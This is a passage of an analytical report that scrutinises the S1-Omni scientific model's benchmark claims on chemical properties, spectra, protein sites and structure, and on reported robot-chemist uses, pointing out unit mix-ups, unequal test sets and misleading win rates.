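Predicting these properties is useful because a drug for the brain has to cross the blood-brain barrier, and any drug that blocks hERG can disturb the heartbeat. On the barrier test, Omni ranked about 86 of 100 pairs correctly, compared with 75 for ChemFM-3B.

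Some of the other leads are very small, and the paper gives no margins of error. FreeSolv contains only 642 molecules. If the team tested on a tenth of them, as is common, a few difficult molecules could decide which model comes first. The paper refers to "reported" specialist results, which suggests the team copied published scores. In that case, the comparison is fair only if the team used the same test molecules.

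The PRC-AUC tests give a reason to doubt this. In the full dataset for CYP2D6, about a fifth of the compounds block the enzyme, so random guessing would score about 0.2. GPT-5.5 scored 0.54, and its scores on all five PRC-AUC tests are between 0.51 and 0.54, although the share of positive cases varies from test to test. This is possibly because the team used test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, which would make 0.5 the chance level. If ChemFM-3B's scores come from the original, unbalanced sets, three of the eight wins could be due to an easier test.

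Omni came within 5% of the specialist on seven more properties, including whether a substance causes mutations and how fast liver cells clear a drug. It scored more than 5% worse on the remaining 33. One of these was solubility in water (the ESOL test), where Omni had an RMSE of 1.22 and ChemFM-3B had one of 0.52. The scale is logarithmic, so Omni's solubility predictions were typically off by a factor of about 17 and ChemFM-3B's by a factor of about 3. Omni scored 0.576 on predicting side effects, not far above chance.

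### Quantum chemistry

Omni had larger errors than the specialist models on all 11 quantum-chemical properties, by factors of about 4 to 49. The paper attributes the gap to the specialist models' training on three-dimensional structures. A SMILES string shows which atoms are connected, but not the distances and angles between them.

Several QM9 properties concern orbitals, the states electrons can occupy in a molecule. HOMO is the energy of the highest occupied orbital, LUMO the energy of the lowest empty one, and the gap is the difference between them. These energies affect how a molecule reacts and what light it absorbs. The orbital scores appear to be in hartrees, a unit equal to 27.2 eV.

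The table compares Omni's average errors with the error from always guessing the mean, which follows from the spread of values across all of QM9.

| QM9 property | Uni-Mol2 | Omni | Guessing the mean (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarizability | 0.305 | 6.74 | 6.3 |
| Heat capacity | 0.144 | 3.00 | 3.2 |
| HOMO | 0.0035 | 0.0224 | 0.016 |
| LUMO | 0.0035 | 0.0242 | 0.039 |
| Gap | 0.0035 | 0.0224 | 0.040 |
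| Dipole moment | 0.089 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| Zero-point energy | 0.0005 | 0.0244 | 0.026 |

If the test molecules are typical of QM9, Omni did worse than a constant guess on polarizability and HOMO, and only slightly better on heat capacity and zero-point energy (the vibrational energy a molecule keeps even at absolute zero). The paper does not make this comparison. Its claim that Omni beat both general models on all 11 properties is true but gives a much more favourable impression.

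One likely cause is the shared decoder, which uses the same weights to predict polarizability, with values around 75, and HOMO, with values around −0.24. Separate decoders gave better numerical predictions in the team's experiments.

### Materials

At least one specialist beat Omni on each of the 12 material properties. The table shows MAD/MAE for the ten numerical ones.

| Property | Better specialist | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Omni |
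|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy | 23.51 | 0.67 | 2.99 |
| Formation energy | 13.00 | 3.35 | 1.51 |
| Band gap | 5.48 | 2.94 | 1.57 |
| Resistance to compression | 4.25 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| Resistance to shearing | 2.62 | 1.39 | 1.85 |
| Maximum solar-cell efficiency | 2.21 | 1.20 | 1.65 |
| Electric field gradient | 2.14 | 0.73 | 1.54 |
| Dielectric constant | 1.58 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| Spillage | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
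| Exfoliation energy | 1.37 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

Omni scored below 1 on spillage and on exfoliation energy (the energy needed to peel a single layer off a crystal), which means guessing the mean would have been more accurate. None of its scores reached the threshold of 5, which the specialists passed on three properties. Omni almost matched the specialists on the dielectric constant, where the better of them scored only 1.58.

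On the two yes-or-no questions, Omni scored a ROC-AUC of 0.623 for whether a crystal is stable and 0.577 for whether it has a direct band gap, which helps a material emit light. MatBERT scored 0.790 and 0.710. A laboratory that used Omni to discard unstable candidates would also discard many stable ones.

The specialists are much smaller models. LLM-Prop has 35 million parameters, about 900 times fewer than S1-VL. The form of the input may explain part of LLM-Prop's advantage. Omni reads crystals as CIF files, which list the size of the repeating unit and the coordinates of its atoms. In *LLM4Mat-Bench*, Rubungo, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that language models handle such files less well than written descriptions, because the files consist mostly of numbers. They used a program that turns a CIF file into sentences about the crystal's symmetry and bonds. The ScienceOne team could easily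 try the same program with Omni.

### The claim made at the launch

According to Zhao, Xu Nan said at the launch on 17 July that version 2.0 leads specialist models in predicting chemical properties and achieves the best results internationally. The results in the paper do not support this. Omni beat the specialist on 8 of the 36 properties of molecules, all of them among the 25 in MoleculeNet and ADMET. Beating ChemFM-3B would not prove that a model is the best in the world either, since the team compared Omni with only one specialist on each property. The paper's summary makes the narrower claim that Omni matches or surpasses specialists on "several benchmarks".

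Omni seems competitive with a specialist on many yes-or-no questions about drugs, but it is much weaker at estimating exact numbers.

### Errors larger than the data allow

Omni's lead over the general models looks enormous on some tests mainly because the general models score so badly. The next table gives RMSE for three MoleculeNet tests. Solubility and lipophilicity are given as base-10 logarithms. Lipophilicity describes how a compound divides between water and octanol, an oily liquid.

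| Test | True values in the dataset | Guessing the mean (approximate) | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility (ESOL) | −11.6 to 1.6 | 2.1 | 68.25 | 19.40 | 1.22 |
| Energy on entering water (FreeSolv) | −25.5 to 3.4 | 3.8 | 29.29 | 38.84 | 0.71 |
| Lipophilicity | −1.5 to 4.5 | 1.2 | 17.83 | 980.16 | 0.88 |

Ignorance of chemistry cannot explain GPT-5.5's score on solubility or Gemini's on lipophilicity, because errors that large require answers far outside the range of real values. Always answering −5 for solubility would never produce an error above 6.6, but GPT-5.5's typical error was ten times that. For lipophilicity, always answering 1.5 limits the error to 3, while Gemini's RMSE was 980.

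A few absurd answers would be enough to produce a very large RMSE. Suppose the lipophilicity test had 420 molecules, a tenth of the dataset, and Gemini got 419 exactly right. For the last one, whose true value is 4.3, it gave the ratio of the molecule's concentration in octanol to its concentration in water, about 20,000, instead of the logarithm of that ratio. That answer would produce an RMSE of about 970.

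Mixed-up units could have the same effect on the solubility score. About 40 milligrams of pentane dissolve in a litre of water, which is −3.3 on the ESOL scale. If a model answered 40, its error would be 43, even though the figure is correct in milligrams per litre. GPT-5.5 cannot have answered in milligrams every time, because some compounds in the dataset are so soluble that its RMSE would be in the thousands or more.

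The orbital energies fit this explanation too. A typical HOMO energy in QM9 is −0.24 hartrees, or −6.5 eV, so a correct answer in eV would count as an error of about 6. Gemini's average error was 4.88 for HOMO, and GPT-5.5's was 4.68 for the gap. The models could have produced errors of this size by answering in eV for some molecules and in hartrees for others.

The paper's account of these tests omits the prompts for the general models and the rules for extracting a number from their answers. Its sample requests to Omni are inconsistent about units. One asks for the solubility of pentane "expressed as log S", while another asks only for "the ESOL aqueous solubility value". Omni can learn the expected unit from its training examples, but a general model given the second request would have to guess. The team could settle the matter by publishing the raw answers, or at least the median errors,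 which a few extreme answers would hardly change.

A later experiment shows how much better a general model can do with clear instructions. In *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*, Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues (2026) drew 100 molecules at random from each of several datasets. They gave the models the true values for 60 of the molecules and asked them to predict the values for the other 40. Their prompts named the property and defined the scale, for example as the base-10 logarithm of solubility in moles per litre.

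They measured the results with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors / sum of squared distances from the mean)

A perfect model scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.92 on solubility, 0.97 on FreeSolv and 0.60 on lipophilicity. If Omni's test molecules were as varied as the full datasets, its errors correspond to scores of about 0.66, 0.97 and 0.46. The two models were tested on different molecules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests Omni has no general advantage over a well-prompted current model on these three properties.

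The experiment does not show what GPT-5.5 would have scored with better prompts, because GPT-6 Astra is a newer model and also had 60 examples to learn from. The models may have memorized some answers, since all these datasets are public. To check for this, Ostarkov and colleagues shuffled the true values among the 60 examples. Claude Opus 5.5 still predicted well on some tests, either because it had memorized the answers or because it ignored the shuffled examples and used chemistry it had learned in training.

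Such errors explain at most part of Omni's lead over the two older models. Units do not affect scores on the 22 tests that use ROC-AUC, PRC-AUC or Spearman correlation, and Omni beat the stronger general model on 18 of them. The prompts could still have affected these scores, for instance if a model answered only yes or no where a probability was needed.

Gemini was the only general model to outscore Omni. It did so eight times, six of them on materials properties, including band gap and formation energy. Gemini also beat both Omni and ChemFM-3B at ranking drugs by how long they stay in the body, with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.52 for Omni and 0.55 for ChemFM-3B.

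### Molecules with unusual properties

Chemists often want a molecule whose properties are more extreme than those of any known one, and a model that is accurate on ordinary molecules may fail there. Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *BOOM*, designed a test for this problem:

1. For each property, estimate how common every value is in the dataset.
2. Set aside the molecules with the rarest values, which tend to lie at the low and high ends.
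3. Set aside a random sample of the remaining molecules as an ordinary test.
4. Train the model on the rest and compare its errors on the two test sets.

The ScienceOne team applied this procedure to eight QM9 properties. The last column gives R² within the unusual molecules, calculated separately for the low and high ends and then averaged.

| Property | RMSE, ordinary molecules | RMSE, unusual molecules | R² at the extremes |
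|---|---|---|---|
| Polarizability | 2.29 | 3.77 | 0.66 |
| Heat capacity | 1.06 | 1.39 | 0.74 |
| Zero-point energy | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.70 |
| Spatial extent of the electrons | 19.29 | 154.64 | 0.46 |
| Dipole moment | 0.80 | 1.92 | −0.57 |
| HOMO | 0.011 | 0.020 | −1.53 |
| LUMO | 0.017 | 0.026 | −1.91 |
| Gap | 0.014 | 0.036 | −3.04 |

Omni's R² for the orbital energies of unusual molecules is negative, even though its errors look small, because R² compares the errors with the differences among those molecules, which are also small. Suppose most molecules have values between 4 and 8, and three unusual ones have 9.0, 9.5 and 10.0. A model trained on few values above 8 predicts 8.4, 8.5 and 8.6. Its RMSE is about 1, which seems acceptable on a scale that runs to 10. Its R² is −5.6, because predicting the average of 9.5 for all three would have been much more accurate.

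A negative R² means only that the predictions are worse than guessing the extreme group's average for every molecule. For the gap, a value of −3.04 implies that Omni's typical error was about twice the spread within that group. *S1-Omni* describes the negative values as a "negative tail correlation" and concludes that the model loses the order of the extreme molecules, but R² alone does not show this. The model in the example puts all three molecules in the right order, and its correlation with the true values is 1.

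The paper's plots show the same pattern as the example, with Omni overestimating low values and underestimating high ones. If a chemist used it to search for molecules with an exceptionally small gap, for example, it would overestimate the gaps of the best candidates, and a strict cut-off might reject all of them. Ranking the candidates would be more useful if Omni puts them in the right order, which the team could check by reporting Spearman correlation at each end of the range.

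The paper also reports that Omni had a lower error on HOMO, LUMO and gap than GotenNet, a specialist that uses the three-dimensional positions of atoms, but this comparison probably mixes units. The paper lists GotenNet's HOMO error on ordinary molecules as 0.052, while Antoniuk and colleagues give an average of 0.0026 for all their three-dimensional models. They tested 15 models, so a single error of 0.052 would push any group's average above 0.003. The GotenNet figures are almost certainly in eV and Omni's in hartrees. In hartrees, GotenNet's HOMO errors would be about 0.002 on ordinary molecules and 0.006 on unusual ones, compared with 0.011 and 0.020 for Omni. GotenNet would then be more accurate than Omni on all eight properties.

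Omni did avoid a serious failure of the Regression Transformer, which writes numbers digit by digit. That model had an RMSE of 74,345 on the polarizability of unusual molecules, and it sometimes misplaced the decimal point, for example by writing 00913 instead of 0.913. Omni uses a weighted sum instead, so it cannot make that kind of mistake, which is a good reason to use a numerical decoder.

This test probably didn't use the released version of Omni. The tested version's RMSE for zero-point energy was 0.009 even on unusual molecules, while the main test gave an average error of 0.0244. RMSE is never smaller than the average error on the same molecules, so the main model must have been much less accurate. The team presumably trained a new decoder on the BOOM data, and the released model may do worse on unusual molecules than the table suggests.

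Other models have the same weakness. None of the 15 that Antoniuk and colleagues tested did well on unusual values of HOMO, LUMO, gap or dipole moment. The researchers suspect that models need direct information about a molecule's electrons, which neither a SMILES string nor a list of atomic positions contains. Pretraining three chemical language models on large collections of molecules reduced their errors on ordinary molecules but not on unusual ones. Adding some extreme molecules to the training data worked better, and improved another model, Chemprop, on seven of eight properties. But this only works if chemists have already found and measured such molecules.

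## July 2026: Omni's scores on spectra and proteins, and overall

Chemists often have to work out a substance's structure from measurements. The ScienceOne team tested Omni on this task with three kinds of spectra, and also tested whether it could predict proteins' shapes and find their working parts. The team then combined all its results into win rates of 95.5% against OpenAI's models and 83.3% against Google's.

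### From a spectrum to a molecule

The bonds in a molecule vibrate like springs, at a frequency roughly proportional to

√(k/μ)

where k is the stiffness of the bond and μ depends on the masses of the two atoms. A triple bond is about three times as stiff as a single bond, so between the same two atoms it vibrates about 1.7 times as fast. An infrared spectrum shows which of these frequencies a molecule absorbs. A Raman spectrum records how laser light changes frequency when it scatters off the molecule, and it can reveal vibrations that infrared light misses. Ultraviolet and visible light moves electrons to higher energy levels, which gives less information about individual bonds.

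In one example from *S1-Omni*, the model receives only an infrared spectrum. Chemists label the positions of peaks in waves per centimetre (cm⁻¹), and Omni's explanation uses both the peaks and the gaps:

- A sharp peak near 2,260 suggests a triple bond, either between two carbon atoms or between carbon and nitrogen.
- There is no peak near 3,300, where a carbon-carbon triple bond at the end of a chain would show up. This favours carbon and nitrogen.
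- Weak signals just above 3,000 could come from a double bond or a ring of three carbon atoms. The lack of a peak between 1,600 and 1,680 favours the ring.
- The lack of a strong peak near 1,700 argues against a double bond between carbon and oxygen.

Many molecules fit these clues. The decoder returned one with a three-atom ring fused to a four-atom ring, which the explanation never mentioned.

SpecFormer, the component that reads the spectra, receives 3,501 measured values each for the infrared and Raman spectra and 601 for the ultraviolet-visible spectrum. It divides each spectrum into short stretches and looks for relations within and between the spectra. The decoder builds each molecule starting from random noise, so two runs on the same spectra can produce different molecules.

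| Measure | GPT-5.5 | DiffSpectra | Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules tested | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Exact structure on the first attempt | 4% | 40.6% | 45.7% |
| Mismatch in bonds (lower is better) | 5.78 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Similarity of chemical groups (1 is perfect) | 0.506 | 0.966 | 0.957 |

With 10,000 molecules, chance is very unlikely to explain Omni's lead of 5.1 percentage points over DiffSpectra. DiffSpectra was slightly better at getting the chemical groups right. GPT-5.5 produced a readable structure for 71 of its 100 molecules, and its last two scores cover only those 71. Gemini-3.1-Pro did not reliably produce readable structures. The team asked both of these models for a file with three-dimensional coordinates for every atom, although a SMILES string would have been easier to write and enough to check which atoms are connected.

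*S1-Omni* attributes the lead over DiffSpectra to S1-VL's hidden states, because the decoder is an existing expert model. But the team also trained Omni's decoder, and the paper reports no test of the same decoder with equal training and no hidden states. The extra training could therefore account for part of the lead.

DiffSpectra's 40.6% is much higher than the 16.01% in the first version of *DiffSpectra*, but it agrees with a revised version, which reports 40.76%. The first version also found the correct structure at least once in 20 attempts for 96.86% of molecules. Twenty independent attempts with a 16.01% chance each would succeed almost equally often:

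1 − (1 − 0.1601)²⁰ = 96.9%

Many of the misses therefore seem to come from the random starting point rather than from spectra the model cannot interpret. *S1-Omni* reports only first-attempt results, but a chemist could ask for several candidates and compare each one's expected spectrum with the measurement.

A competing model, described in *MAST* (2026), builds this kind of search into its method. It uses small structural pieces as intermediate clues and searches through partly finished molecules for those that best fit the spectra. *MAST* reports 94.89% exact recovery on the same collection of molecules, far above Omni's rate, though it notes that the three spectra cannot distinguish a molecule from its mirror image. The search probably requires more computing than a single attempt by Omni, so the comparison is not entirely equal. *S1-Omni* does not include this model in its comparison,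 and Omni's lead over DiffSpectra does not make it the best at the task.

### Simulated spectra and small molecules

The test collection, QM9S, contains about 130,000 molecules made from five elements, each with at most nine atoms besides hydrogen. Its infrared spectra come from quantum-chemical calculations, according to *Latent Diffusion-Based 3D Molecular Recovery from Vibrational Spectra* (2026). *Vib2Conf* (2026) calls the collection "relatively simple" and reports that several models pick the right molecule from a library about 97% of the time. Picking from a library is easier than building a structure from scratch, but the result suggests these spectra contain enough information to identify most of the molecules.

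Real samples are harder because their spectra contain noise and depend on how the chemist prepared the sample. *HARMONY* (2026) includes a test with measured spectra. In one question, the infrared spectrum comes from a film and the Raman spectrum from a pure liquid. The substance, C₉H₁₈O₂, has 11 atoms besides hydrogen, so it is too large for QM9S.

That question supplies the formula, while Omni's test lists only the spectra as input. Chemists can get the formula by mass spectrometry, which weighs molecules and their fragments. *DiSE* (2025), which describes a model that uses a different measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, calls the formula indispensable. That model also became less accurate as molecules got larger. Omni's 45.7% therefore applies to small molecules under clean conditions, and its accuracy on a typical drug could be much lower.

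A failure in the Omni paper shows why chemists combine methods. Given only a Raman spectrum, Omni returned a molecule without oxygen, though the correct one contained it. Its explanation ruled out a carbon-oxygen double bond on the grounds that there was no strong peak for one. Such bonds often give weak peaks in Raman spectra but strong ones in infrared spectra, so an infrared spectrum might have exposed the mistake. According to the paper, the incorrect explanation misled the decoder. But the decoder does not read the explanation, so a misreading of the input could have caused both errors.

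### Binding sites on proteins

Proteins perform many of their functions by binding to other molecules, usually with only some of their amino acids. Knowing which amino acids bind helps researchers design drugs and antibodies.

The team tested Omni on all seven kinds of site that its decoder can look for. One measure available for every kind is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0 for random guessing:

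MCC = (recall − false-alarm rate) × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

Here p is the share of amino acids that belong to the site, and q is the share that the model marks. Suppose 20 of a protein's 200 amino acids belong to a site, and a model marks 30, 12 of them correctly. Its recall is 12/20, or 60%, and its false-alarm rate is 18/180, or 10%. With p = 0.10 and q = 0.15, the MCC is 0.42.

| What the site touches | Best specialist | Better general model | Omni |
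|---|---|---|---|
| Another protein | Not given | 0.088 | 0.513 |
| An antibody (the site is called an epitope) | 0.340 (RoBep) | 0.076 | 0.493 |
| A small molecule, such as a drug | 0.303 (GraphBind) | 0.101 | 0.366 |
| A metal ion (average of nine) | 0.655 (LABind) | 0.251 | 0.467 |
| An antibody's target (the site is called a paratope) | 0.659 (ParaSurf) | 0.240 | 0.361 |
| DNA | 0.567 (MegSite) | 0.132 | 0.436 |
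| RNA | 0.516 (SPLiNet) | 0.090 | 0.294 |

Omni led the specialists on the first three kinds of site and trailed them on the other four. For sites that touch another protein, Omni had a PRC-AUC of 0.666, compared with 0.540 for the specialist MPBind. Its clearest win was on epitopes, where it beat six specialists.

Omni's win over GraphBind on small molecules is doubtful. The proportion of binding sites in each test, p, can be calculated from the published precision, recall and MCC. On DNA, p is about 6% for both Omni and MegSite, as expected if they were tested on the same data. On small molecules, it is about 4.6% for Omni but only 2.3% for GraphBind, which suggests that their test data were prepared differently. If sites had been as rare in Omni's test as in GraphBind's, Omni's recall and false-alarm rate would give an MCC of about 0.28, slightly below GraphBind's 0.303. Omni led by only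 0.880 to 0.870 on ROC-AUC, which does not depend on how common the sites are.

The paratope scores have the same problem. The implied share is about 24% for Omni and 11% for ParaSurf, so the size of ParaSurf's lead is uncertain. But ParaSurf also had a much higher ROC-AUC (0.967 against Omni's 0.757).

*S1-Omni* attributes the losses mainly to Omni's use of protein sequences without three-dimensional structures. That is plausible for antibodies, which have to fit their targets closely. But Omni had higher ROC-AUC scores than GraphBind and MPBind, which do use structures. The mix of training proteins may also matter, because related proteins often bind other molecules in the same places, and the paper does not specify how closely a training protein could resemble a test protein.

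Precision may be the most useful figure for laboratory work. Omni's precision on DNA-binding sites was 38%, so if a biologist altered ten of the amino acids it marked, about four would belong to the real site. Its recall was 59%, meaning it missed about two-fifths of the amino acids in those sites.

### Why written positions fail

In the team's paratope experiment, written lists of positions had an F1 score near zero, while the final decoder reached 0.536. This result explains much of the gap between Omni and the general models.

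The mismatched list in the paper's DNA example includes "R6", meaning the amino acid arginine at position 6, but position 6 holds proline and the nearest arginines are at positions 5 and 7. For all 11 mismatches, an amino acid of the named type lies one or two places away. The language model seems to choose real amino acids and then miscount their positions. It has no simple way to count because it processes a sequence in tokens that can cover several letters. The decoder works through the amino acids one by one, so it does not need to count.

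The evidence doesn't fully support *S1-Omni*'s conclusion that text generation alone cannot locate sites precisely. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro also wrote out positions for the paratope test and scored 0.407 and 0.466, while the team's design without ESM2 scored about 0.30. However, if about 24% of the amino acids belong to a site, marking every amino acid would score about 0.39, only slightly less than GPT-5.5.

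A general model that could run a line of code would not have to count by itself, so the low scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini may partly reflect how they had to answer rather than what they know about proteins.

### Protein structure

To compare a predicted protein structure with the true one, a program lays one over the other and measures the distance d between the two positions of each amino acid. The TM-score is then

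TM = average of 1 / (1 + (d/d₀)²)

where d₀ depends on the length of the protein and is about 0.6 nanometres for 250 amino acids. A perfectly placed amino acid counts as 1, and one that is d₀ away counts as a half.

The team tested how much different kinds of extra information helped SimpleFold-700M, Omni's decoder for protein structures. One kind was secondary structure, meaning which stretches of a protein form spirals, flat strands or loops. The table also gives lDDT, which measures whether neighbouring atoms are the right distance apart.

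| Extra information for SimpleFold | TM-score | lDDT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8288 | 0.7724 |
| Omni's hidden state | 0.8291 | 0.7709 |
| S1-VL's hidden state | 0.8298 | 0.7725 |
| Predicted secondary structure | 0.8252 | 0.7700 |
| True secondary structure | 0.8318 | 0.6782 |

*S1-Omni* concludes that hidden states formed through scientific reasoning improve structure prediction, but the paper's figures give little support for this. Before rounding, Omni's hidden state raised the mean TM-score by 0.00037. The paper reports the mean and median of five measures, and of these ten figures, only the mean TM-score and the median distance error improved, while the other eight got slightly worse. SimpleFold starts from random noise, so its results can vary between runs, but the paper reports no repeated runs or margins of error.

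Giving SimpleFold the true secondary structure, which comes from the correct answer, raised the TM-score by only 0.0031, about eight times the gain from Omni's hidden state. It also made lDDT much worse. This test shows that extra information can reach SimpleFold and affect the overall shape, but it does not show that Omni's hidden states contain any useful information about the structure.

S1-VL's hidden state produced a higher TM-score than Omni's, so Omni's additional scientific training did not help here either. The team could test more directly whether scientific reasoning raises the score by training the same connection with a constant list of numbers in place of the hidden state. If the TM-score rose by a similar amount, the gain would not be due to scientific reasoning.

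Omni's structures are still good, but almost entirely because of SimpleFold. Omni scored below several specialist models, including AlphaFold2 (0.863) and ESMFold (0.853). When the team asked Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 to predict the structure directly, they scored 0.318 and 0.112.

### What the overall win rates count

*S1-Omni* reports that Omni beat the GPT family on 95.5% of 66 tasks and the Gemini family on 83.3%. For tasks that require an image, the opponents were GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2. The table counts the results by group, and its last column uses the best specialist in the paper for each task.

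| Group | Tasks | Wins over GPT | Wins over Gemini | Wins over specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules and materials | 48 | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| Molecules from spectra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Protein sites | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protein structure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Image editing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Image drawing | 3 | 1 | 1 | No specialist |
| Total | 65 | 63 | 55 | 16 of 62 |

The published percentages correspond to 63 and 55 wins out of 66 tasks, so the paper's total seems to include one task that its results tables do not list separately. The extra task hardly affects the rates.

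Almost three-quarters of the tasks concern properties, so the win rates mostly measure performance on those tasks. Six tasks involve just three liver enzymes and together count six times as much as protein structure prediction. The same models could have very different win rates on a different selection of tasks.

A count of wins also doesn't show how large they were. Omni beat Gemini by only 0.696 to 0.674 at predicting whether a drug taken by mouth reaches the bloodstream, but that win counts as much as its lead of 0.829 to 0.318 on protein structure. Some of the largest leads on properties may come from mixed-up units in the general models' answers. Omni can also win with a poor result. On RNA sites, it easily beat both general models but found only 42% of the amino acids involved, and most of those it marked were wrong.

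Against specialist models, Omni won 16 of 62 comparisons, or about a quarter. This is arguably a more useful figure for a laboratory that already has good software for its task. The 16 wins include the doubtful small-molecule result and the lead over DiffSpectra, which would have been a loss if the team had compared Omni with the model in *MAST* instead.

### General models without tools

The team gave every system only text and images, which it describes as making the comparison equal. But the general models lack specialist components such as Omni's ESM2, SimpleFold and SpecFormer. GPT-5.5 had to write three-dimensional coordinates as text, a task few researchers would give a language model.

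If GPT-5.5 had passed each sequence in the protein structure test to a tool, SimpleFold-700M, its TM-score would have been 0.8288 instead of 0.1118, and Omni's lead would have almost disappeared. Tools might help less with predicting properties, because a model would first have to find a suitable program.

The comparison measures how much each model can do without outside software. Omni's results are good by that standard, and a laboratory may value having many functions in one package. But the win rates cannot show whether Omni is more useful to a scientist than a general model with scientific tools. The team could test this by giving the general models access to the same specialist programs, or by adding GPT-Rosalind and Claude Science to the comparison.

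### The blind test against Claude Science

A day after the launch, the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 published *中国队交卷，盲测打爆Claude！科学多模态统一AI来了* (2026), whose headline claims that ScienceOne "crushed" Claude in a blind test. According to the introduction, ScienceOne scored higher than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Science and others on a set of real research tasks judged by an unnamed third-party AI model.

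The test the article then describes is smaller, with a single question that ScienceOne, Claude Science and GPT-5.5 each answered. 新智元 writes that "we" ran the test, so the claim appears to come from the outlet itself. No known primary source gives the full answers, scoring rules and scores. *S1-Omni* contains no blind test and no results for Claude Science.

The question was about a Bell state, a pair of entangled quantum bits (qubits) whose measurement results are linked. The systems had to simulate how random noise weakens that link. ScienceOne built the circuit and simulated the noise with Qiskit, an open-source package for quantum computing. The test therefore involved the whole platform with its tools, whereas the win rates in *S1-Omni* are for Omni without outside tools.

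This problem has an exact answer. If noise replaces one of the two qubits with a completely random one with probability p, a standard measure of entanglement called concurrence is

C = 1 − 3p/2

until it reaches zero at p = 2/3. Anyone could check the main numbers against this formula without asking an AI model to judge them. A judge that marks whole reports may also reward length or attractive charts, even if it does not know which system wrote which report.

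One question is far too little to rank the three systems, since ScienceOne would come first a third of the time even if all were equally good. The article also gives 95.5% as Omni's win rate against GPT-5.5 alone, but the paper's figure includes image tasks against GPT-Image-2.

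## July 2026: reported uses in laboratories and literature review

CAS and the ScienceOne team presented Omni in July 2026 with test scores and results from working laboratories. At the launch, Zhao reported uses in fluid mechanics, astronomy, chemistry and literature review. Two days later, Xu Nan added figures for catalysts and fluids, according to iFeng Tech.

| Use | Main partner or builder | Reported result |
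|---|---|---|
| Robot chemist | University of Science and Technology of China | 462 samples made and measured; 8 of the top 20 candidates beat the previous best |
| Catalyst agent | Shanghai Institute of Ceramics | 38% more catalytic activity; design in under 30 minutes instead of months |
| Fluid simulation | Institute of Mechanics | A result within 10 seconds, with an error within 5% |
| Star-spectrum agent | National Astronomical Observatories | About 50% better at identifying rare objects |
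| Literature compass | Wenge AI | A review within 3 hours, 90% correct attribution, nearly 40,000 reviews |

Neither article cites a paper for these results. The institutes' related publications on chemistry, catalysts and star spectra explain the likely methods and show what each institute could already do without ScienceOne.

### The robot chemist, from request to tested sample

The University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), which belongs to CAS, built its first robot chemist in 2022. According to CAS's *World's First All-round AI-Chemist Equipped with Scientific Data Intelligence* (2024), the system could already read papers, propose experiments, and make and test samples. It also had a database of 80 million compounds and 10 million reactions.

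*A multi-agent-driven robotic AI chemist enabling autonomous chemical research on demand* (2024) describes a later version, ChemAgents, in which one agent talks to the researcher and directs four others. All of them ran on Llama-3-70B, a language model from the American company Meta. In the July 2026 version, ScienceOne is the base model and directs five agents. MindSpore, the website of a Huawei AI framework, explains what the ChemAgents agents do, and the new ones have similar roles. A full loop would run roughly as follows:

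1. A researcher types a request, for example for a catalyst that turns ethanol into acetate at a low voltage, and the system splits it into tasks.
2. The literature agent extracts known recipes and conditions from papers.
3. The design agent writes a procedure and checks that its steps make sense.
4. The machine agent translates the procedure into code for the robots, which mix and process the ingredients.
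5. Instruments measure what the sample consists of and how well it works.
6. The simulation agent uses the results to predict how untested recipes would perform.
7. The optimisation agent picks the next recipes, and the loop returns to step 3.

The prediction step is necessary because there are too many possible recipes to make them all. If a catalyst contains five metals and their shares can change in steps of 1%, there are about 3.8 million combinations. The system screened on the order of ten million candidates by computer and made 462 samples, or about one for every 20,000 candidates.

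An earlier project by the USTC group shows one way to make the choice in step 7. Luo, Xie and colleagues, in *Physics-informed, dual-objective optimization of high-entropy-alloy nanozymes by a robotic AI chemist*, used Bayesian optimisation to look for alloys that imitate a natural enzyme. In a common form of this method, each untested recipe gets a score of

μ + κσ

where μ is the predicted performance, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and κ sets how much the search favours the unknown. With κ = 1, a recipe predicted at 9 ± 3 scores 12 and one predicted at 10 ± 1 scores 11, so the robot would test the first. Its result would also teach the model more.

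*Supervised multi-agent discovery* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the group's most recent published catalyst, a mixture of 35% cobalt, 32% nickel, 23% iron, 5% manganese and 5% zinc that turns ethanol into acetate. More than 97% of its product was acetate, and a device built with it ran for over 300 hours. The system used to find it has separate components that plan the work, check it and carry it out, and riskier actions have to pass a safety check. But the paper's summary mentions neither ScienceOne nor 462 samples, so this may be a different project from the one presented in July.

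### What "8 of the top 20" could mean

The success rate depends on when the system ranked its candidates. If it predicted the 20 most promising recipes and then tested them, 8 of the 20, or 40%, beat the previous best. If it ranked the 462 samples after measuring them, any sample that beat the old record would be near the top by definition, and the success rate would be 8 in 462, or 1.7%.

The launch reports don't specify the material, the property or the size of the improvement. A small improvement could be luck, since the highest of several hundred measurements tends to include a favourable error. Retesting the eight materials alongside fresh samples of the previous best material would show how much of the improvement is real.

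Zhao also reports that the system ran stably for more than 1,500 hours. If that period covers all 462 samples, each took a little over three hours on average. Neither article gives an equivalent time for chemists or for the robot under its earlier software.

Jiang Jun, who works on the USTC robot, and two co-authors wrote in 科技导报 that AI in chemistry faces three bottlenecks: too little good data, the limits of human thinking and slow experimental checks. A robot chemist helps with the data and the experimental checks. The robots and much of the method predate ScienceOne, which probably contributed the language model that replaced Llama. Testing both models on the same robot, with the same number of experiments, would measure that contribution.

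### The catalyst with 38% more activity

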